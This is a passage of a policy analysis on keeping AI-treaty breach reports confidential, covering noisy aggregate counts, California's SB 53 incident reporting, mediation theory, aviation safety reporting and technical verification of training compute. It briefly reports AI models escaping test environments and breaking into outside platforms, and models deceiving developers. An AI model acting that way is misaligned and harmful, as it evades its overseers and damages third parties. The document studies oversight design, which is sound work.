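| 1 | 39% | 22% | 15% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 15% | 22% | 39% |

Even if nobody had broken the limit, the body would report three or more violators in about one year out of seven. If A had broken it, the most likely report would be zero violators. Any government that disliked the result could dismiss it as noise and would often be right.

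At ε = 3, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.47, and the body would publish a true count of 1 correctly about 78% of the time. But e^3 is about 20, so B's suspicion of A could rise from 10% to 69%. Any value of ε that gives the other states a reliable count of one also gives B strong evidence against A.

Repetition weakens the protection too, because readers can average several noisy figures. If the body published four fresh estimates of the same count at ε = 0.5, the four values of ε would add up to 2, and B's suspicion could rise from 10% to 45%. A noisy total of compute would be even less useful than a noisy count, because a single run can change the total enormously and the noise must be large enough to hide it. If the body capped each state's contribution at 10^25 FLOP, the noise would have a standard deviation of 2.8 × 10^25, seven times the size of A's run.

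### California's confidential reports

California's SB 53 provides for confidential reporting by AI companies and for anonymous summaries. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the secure portal that companies use to file. Large developers also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

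The public can't obtain the incident reports under the state's public-records law, though officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the office must write an annual report that anonymises and aggregates information about the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. CalMatters (2025) noted that readers won't learn which AI models were involved.

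Nobody can yet judge how well this works. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and none was on file in August 2026, according to the state's register of official reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

The first summary may also contain too few incidents to hide who reported them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that an incident without actual harm counts only if a model has deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover OpenAI's incident. Even if it had, an anonymous entry about test models breaking into another company's platform would not have hidden OpenAI's identity, because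 OpenAI had already described its part in the Hugging Face breach.

Broader reporting would make the summaries more informative and more anonymous, because one company's incident is much harder to identify among dozens than when it is the only one. In November 2026 California published recommendations, not yet law, to expand incident reporting. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

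### Why pooling suits companies better than states

Aggregated reporting quickly gets better at hiding which companies had incidents as the number of companies grows. If 60 companies reported an incident in a year, the same Laplace noise would put the published count off by about 5%, and no reader could tell whether a particular company was among them. If only one company reported an incident but 20 were equally likely to have been responsible, a reader would assign each a 5% probability. Far fewer than 20 companies are at the frontier, so an incident that needed the most advanced models would still be fairly easy to attribute.

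A treaty also differs in who receives the reports. California's emergency office, like the EPA, doesn't compete with the companies that report to it. It knows who filed each report and can call them the same day, and it withholds the name only from the public and from competitors. In a treaty between A and B, each state's competitor is the other member.

Whether aggregated reporting is enough depends mostly on its purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. An annual count can show a lawmaker whether models are escaping their test environments more often, but a treaty body that wants to stop a training run needs to know which building it is in.

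Even for policy, a summary can leave out important details. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that a company isn't punished for looking for problems. But they also want to know how secure OpenAI's test environment was, what instructions the models had, and how long the company took to notice the break-in. Companies would have to answer such questions separately for each incident, and the answers would often identify them.

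### An unattributed breach

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could ask Belarus, Russia and Ukraine for plans and offer them money only because they knew which countries would be late. Under aggregated reporting, a treaty body that knew the names could still help in private, but other states could not offer their own help or question the violator.

They would also suspect one another. Suppose A trained the oversized model, but five states, including A, could have done it and were equally likely to. Each of the four innocent states then sees a 25% chance that the violator was A, and the same chance for each of the other three innocent states. That makes 12 false suspicions and four true ones. Under the threat mechanism that Carnegie and Carson describe, a breach attributed to A alarms only the states that fear A, whereas an unattributed breach can alarm any state that fears one of the five.

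Innocent states therefore have a reason to clear themselves, which may end A's anonymity. If three of them invite inspectors and prove they kept to the limit, only A and one other state remain under suspicion. The other state then has a strong reason to do the same. This is the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, and A stays anonymous only if the other states find it too burdensome to prove their innocence.

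Regular declarations of compliance create the same problem. If states publish them, A's will be missing in the year that the body reports a single anonymous breach, which identifies A. A treaty that required declarations would have to keep them confidential to preserve anonymity, and other states would then have to rely on the body's assurance that everyone else had signed.

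## Trusted intermediaries, human and technical

A might let the treaty body name it, as long as B learned almost nothing else. A trusted intermediary is a person, institution or technical system that receives the details and passes on only an agreed conclusion. Here the conclusion could be: "State A trained a model with less than five times the permitted compute and has corrected the breach." Other states would know whom to question and whether the danger had passed, but B would not get the chip count, the dates or the test scores.

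A has to trust the intermediary to keep the details secret, and B has to trust its conclusion without seeing the evidence.

### Why a state might tell a mediator the truth

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two states that dispute something they both want. Each is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Each reports its strength privately to a mediator, who cannot check the reports or impose a settlement. She then proposes a division or walks away. If she walks away, or if either state rejects her proposal, the states fight.

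Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, used a version with simple numbers. The prize is worth 1, and each state has an even chance of being strong. War shrinks the prize to 0.7. A strong state takes all of that from a weak one, while two evenly matched states can expect 0.35 each. The mediator follows a rule that both states know:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
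|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong state and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, otherwise an equal split |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split with probability 1/2, otherwise walks away |

A weak state could bluff in the hope of getting 0.7. If everyone else is honest, its expected share is

honest report = 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × (5/8 × 0.3 + 3/8 × 0.5) = 0.4375

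false report = 1/2 × (5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.5) + 1/2 × (1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0) = 0.4375

The first half of each line covers a weak opponent, and the second half covers a strong one. Bluffing gains the state nothing, because if the opponent is strong, the bluff could make the mediator walk away.

The rule also keeps a strong state from fighting when it is offered an equal split, because the state cannot tell whether its opponent is weak. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the opponent is weak is 3/7, so the expected value of war is 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the offer. If both states are honest and accept the mediator's proposals, they avoid war 87.5% of the time.

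If the states reported directly to each other, a strong state would know when its opponent was weak and would refuse an equal split. Admitting weakness would then hurt a state more, and only a greater risk of war could deter bluffing. The formulas of Hörner and colleagues imply that two states that both claimed to be strong would have to fight 80% of the time instead of 50%, and that the overall chance of peace would fall to 80%.

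The secret in this model is weakness, whereas A wants to hide strength. But the same principle could help A, because the intermediary would publish the same conclusion for several different sets of facts. "Less than five times the permitted compute" describes a mediocre AI system as well as one two years ahead, so a laboratory with a better method has less to lose by reporting it. The model also shows that confidentiality isn't enough unless false reports carry a risk, which under a treaty would come from inspections.

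Casella and colleagues tried the game on 144 people, mostly students. Weak players admitted their weakness 31% of the time when they wrote directly to their opponent, 38% when another student mediated, and 57% when a computer mediated by following the published rule. But peace was no more common with the computer than with direct messages.

One reason is that the best rule offers strong players no more than they expect from war. If a tenth of weak players bluff, a strong player who is offered 0.5 can expect about 0.503 from war. The player then gains almost nothing by refusing, yet the refusal destroys the agreement. A treaty body should therefore choose terms that states clearly prefer to conflict, even if a finely balanced rule is better in theory. The experiment also suggests that people are franker with a machine whose rule they know, though the student mediators had no training and no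 reputation to protect.

### When B would believe the conclusion

Mediators also have their own interests. Kydd (2003) objects in *Which Side Are You On?* that the mediator in such models is an automaton. In the example, she walks away half the time when both states say they are strong, although both would have accepted an equal split. A person who wanted peace would be very tempted to propose the split anyway. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator who cannot commit to walking away may be no more effective than direct talks.

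In Kydd's model, a mediator with independent information advises a state to make a concession because its opponent will fight. A mediator who only wants to prevent war would say this whether or not it was true, so the state has no reason to believe the advice. The state would believe a mediator who shared its interests, because such a mediator would also tell it when the opponent was bluffing. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but his sympathies were with Britain and the Argentine generals ignored him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin gave Serbia a similar warning about NATO, and Serbia, which regarded Russia as a friend, gave way.

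A treaty body has a similar credibility problem if its main interest is preserving the treaty, because it would then like to announce that every breach was small and corrected. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A has really erased its model, and the body always certifies a genuine erasure. Its certificate raises B's confidence from 50% to only 56% if it would also certify 80% of false claims of erasure, but to 91% if it would certify only 10% of them.

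B would most readily believe one of its own allies, but A would be least willing to send its test scores to one. A reputation for honesty would give B another reason to believe an intermediary. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that a mediator's wish to preserve such a reputation can make up for limited bias or indifference. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that democracies face worse consequences for deceiving the parties, because their news media are more likely to find out. But a body that handles one serious breach every few years would build a reputation slowly, and B could seldom discover whether the body's earlier conclusions had been true.

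### Making breaches cheaper

An intermediary that helps states confess breaches could also encourage those breaches. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) extends the mediation model by letting each state decide in secret whether to arm before the dispute begins. The risk of war helps deter states from arming. Direct peace talks reduce that risk for any given level of arms, so more states arm. When arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive, the extra arms raise the overall risk of war by more than the talks reduce it.

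Confidential mediation avoids this in their model. The mediator sometimes gives a strong state only half the prize when its opponent is weak. This rule is designed to stop weak states from pretending to be strong, but it also gives them less reason to become strong because it makes strength less rewarding.

The earlier model of confession shows how the problem could arise under an AI treaty. If A would lose 40 from disclosure and 10 from the full penalty, and has even odds of being detected, it expects to lose 25 by breaking the limit and staying silent. Suppose an intermediary that never leaks reduces the loss from disclosure to 2. Under full leniency, A can then break the limit, confess and lose only 2. Even with the full penalty, A would still confess, because it would lose 12 rather than an expected 25. An intermediary that protects the secret well therefore makes leniency mostly unnecessary.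 But a loss of 12 deters A less than a loss of 25, so the treaty body should also take away what A gained, by requiring it to surrender the model and barring it from using the new method in later runs.

### NASA and the aviation regulator

American aviation has relied on an intermediary since 1975. Pilots and other workers who make a dangerous mistake may hesitate to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. They can report instead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on the FAA's behalf. NASA, which has no power over airlines, removes the reporter's identity and passes on the safety lesson. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the report for enforcement. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), the system has received more than two million reports, some of which contained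 information unavailable anywhere else.

Their review covers reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicines, cybersecurity and dams. They found that systems rarely try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because someone who expects a fine will not volunteer information. Reporting is usually mandatory for serious harm and voluntary for near misses. An AI treaty would need both to learn from breaches and to punish them, since an over-limit run is a serious breach even if it harms nobody. It could follow the aviation model by having one office receive A's account and a second office set the penalty. The second office would know only that the run was below five times the limit.

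Wei and Heim distinguish between anonymity for individuals and for organisations. Individuals fear reprisals, sometimes even when a system is anonymous. When the law requires companies to report, most systems identify the company, at least to the body that receives the report. Anonymous reports are hard to follow up, and a treaty body would need to follow up A's. Confidentiality therefore looks more suitable than anonymity for states.

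Mandatory rules also need careful wording. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key. A treaty that required states to report only completed training runs would give a laboratory a reason to stop a run at 99% to avoid reporting it.

Even a neutral receiver may get few reports. NASA also runs a reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, partly because competition makes developers reluctant to share technical information. Competition also makes states reluctant to share such information.

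### Who could do the job between AI powers

NASA was suitable as an intermediary because it understood aircraft and did not regulate airlines. It would be much harder to find an organisation that understands the most advanced AI and has no stake in it. Its staff would have to read the records of a huge training run and notice what is missing, and most people with that experience have probably worked for laboratories in the countries that the treaty is meant to restrain.

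A neutral country could host the intermediary, but it would have to hire some of these people or train its own. It might also want its own AI industry, and then A would worry about telling its secrets to a future competitor. An international agency could recruit more widely, but each additional expert would make a leak more likely. The agency would also be a target for B's intelligence service, because it would hold the secrets of every state that had admitted a breach.

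Dividing the work would reduce the damage from a single spy. To calculate how efficient A's methods are, B needs both the compute and the test scores. One team could check the chip records and another could test the model, with neither seeing the other's results. If each team has a 10% chance of leaking and the leaks are independent, B has only a 1% chance of getting both. But no one on either team could spot a problem that appears only when the results are compared, such as a model far too good for the compute A declared. A very small group, or a machine, would have to make that comparison.

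### Replacing the person with a machine

An intermediary that really is an automaton, the kind Kydd complains about, has an advantage. It has no stake in saving the treaty and can follow a published rule even when the result is unwelcome. Engineers can build something like this in several ways, which differ mainly in what the two states would have to trust.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What must be trusted |
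|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A's training log, which never leaves A | A proof that the log meets an agreed condition | The mathematics, the software and the log itself |
| Secure joint computation | Figures that each party has split into random pieces | One agreed answer | That the holders will not all pool their pieces |
| Confidential computing | An encrypted model and encrypted tests | The result and a signed record of which code ran | The chip's designer, its manufacturer and its secret key |
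| Jointly checked hardware | Samples of the run, or data passing between chips | Whether they match what A declared | Equipment that both states have inspected and guard |

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Imagine a colour-blind person who holds two balls and doubts that they differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, then shows them to a friend and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person is convinced that the colours differ, but he still does not know what either colour is.

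A's laboratory would first publish a hash of its training log, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the log. It would then prove that the log with this fingerprint records fewer than 5 × 10^24 operations and ends with the model that A is surrendering. Proving that a total is below a limit is fairly easy, but proving that every step of the training took place as recorded is extremely slow. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, and leading language models have hundreds of billions. AI has also recently discovered weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so a treaty would need a way to replace a method that fails.

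Secure joint computation lets several parties calculate an answer from figures that none of them reveals. Suppose A's figure is 4, in units of 10^24 FLOP. A could split it into 61, 77 and 66, which add up to 204, of which only the last two digits count, and give one number to each of three organisations. Any two of them together hold only random numbers, but all three can add or compare figures and announce that A's is less than 5. Computers can do this quickly for a few totals. Running a large AI model this way would slow it down enormously, and if A enters a false figure, the answer will be false too.

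Confidential computing is much faster because the chip works on the real data inside a locked area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Scher and Thiergart describe using this feature of Nvidia's chips to evaluate a model. The chip would run only code that both states had approved. It would hide A's model from B and B's test questions from A, and a comparison of fingerprints would show whether A had submitted the right model. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its signed records.

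Nvidia is an American company, so China would also have to trust an American design to protect its secrets. Baker and colleagues propose open designs that anyone can examine, along with scans of finished chips to check that the factory followed the design. Engineers still have to develop a reliable way to compare the scans with the design, and existing AI chips might need replacing if they prove insecure.

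Jointly checked hardware avoids some of this by adding simpler devices around the AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, which record the data that chips exchange. A small separate cluster, which both states had inspected and could guard together, would then compare that data with the declared work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar combination of special-purpose devices in each data centre and a jointly verified data centre to analyse their output in private.

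The joint data centre would need to repeat only part of the run. A could divide its log into 10,000 segments and publish their fingerprints. A random draw would then select 300 segments for the centre to rerun. If 1% of the segments were false, the chance of selecting at least one would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the check would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in about 35 days. Researchers still need tests that can detect code and data designed to pass this kind of spot check.

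None of this equipment is ready for use between hostile states. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify an agreement to regulate computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one device, a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure beside each AI chip. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If A and B signed a treaty now, they would have to start with human intermediaries.

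### The run that nobody declared

A proof can show that a declared run stayed below five times the limit, but it cannot rule out that A carried out another run elsewhere. The log might be complete and genuine while a second laboratory trains a larger model on chips the treaty body has never seen.

The treaty body therefore has to account for every known data centre and look for hidden ones. For the known ones, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding up the hours each chip spent on verified work and checking whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

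Inspectors have to account for chip use precisely. Suppose A has 10,000 declared H100s, which provide a million chip-days in 100 days. A run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would use about 29,000 of those chip-days, or 2.9%. If inspectors can account for the chips' work only to within 5%, they could miss the entire run. A larger data centre would require even more precision, because the same run would use a smaller share of its chip-days.

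Hidden chips are harder still, because they may be spread across many buildings. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, 19 clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to stay off the register, could together reach the training limit in about 100 days.

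An intermediary could therefore honestly support only part of the agreed conclusion. It could confirm that A exceeded the limit and, with good records, that the declared run was below five times the limit. It could not prove that A has corrected the breach, if that means no copy of the model survives. It could honestly report only that inspectors watched the laboratory erase the copies it had declared. B's spies would still have to look for any others, as they would without an intermediary.

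### What the conclusion gives away

Even if an intermediary reports only a short conclusion, B learns that a laboratory in A was able to exceed the limit. B's spies then know which country to search, as they would after a published count of breaches. The intermediary can ensure that B starts that search without A's records, but it cannot prevent the search.

The wording of the conclusion can reveal more than intended if officials choose it after the breach. B would wonder why it mentions five times the limit and not two or ten, and might guess that the true figure was just below five. The treaty should fix a few bands in advance and require the intermediary to use the one that applies. If the intermediary normally reports within a month, a delay would also suggest that it had found problems with A's account.

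Follow-up questions would reveal more. Suppose B knows that A's run used between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and may ask the intermediary whether it was above or below a figure of B's choice. Each well-chosen question halves the range on a logarithmic scale, so after four, B would know A's compute to within about 15%. If B could ask about test scores in the same way, it could work out how efficient A's methods were. Repeated questions weaken the protection that coarse answers give, much as repeated publication weakens the protection that random noise gives. The treaty therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the detail of each answer.

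### A judgement that B cannot inspect

B may reject these intermediaries and insist on using its own analysts, as Scher and colleagues expected the United States and China to do. A government that believes its survival is at stake will be reluctant to take an international official's word, and it may trust a sealed machine even less.

B can inspect the intermediary without inspecting A. B's engineers could examine the code, take apart randomly chosen devices and help guard the joint data centre. They could also test the staff with mock training logs of known size, some of them falsified. If the staff misjudged one case in ten, 30 such tests would reveal at least one mistake about 96% of the time. B could also pass on intelligence that contradicted A's account, as governments have done with the nuclear inspection agency, and ask the intermediary to look again.

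A could also let B check the conclusion later, though this would not help B decide what to do in the first week. If B holds the fingerprint of A's log from the day of the confession, the intermediary can open the log after four years, when it has lost most of its value, and B can confirm that nobody has altered it since. This would give the intermediary the kind of track record that Kydd's argument requires, because B would eventually discover a false conclusion.

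B's willingness to wait will depend on how much it has to lose. It might accept a conclusion about a run less than five times the limit, especially if it could match such a run itself. If it suspected a run a hundred times over the limit, it would probably demand the evidence, whatever the treaty provided. But if A expects such a demand to expose a valuable secret, it will probably not confess.
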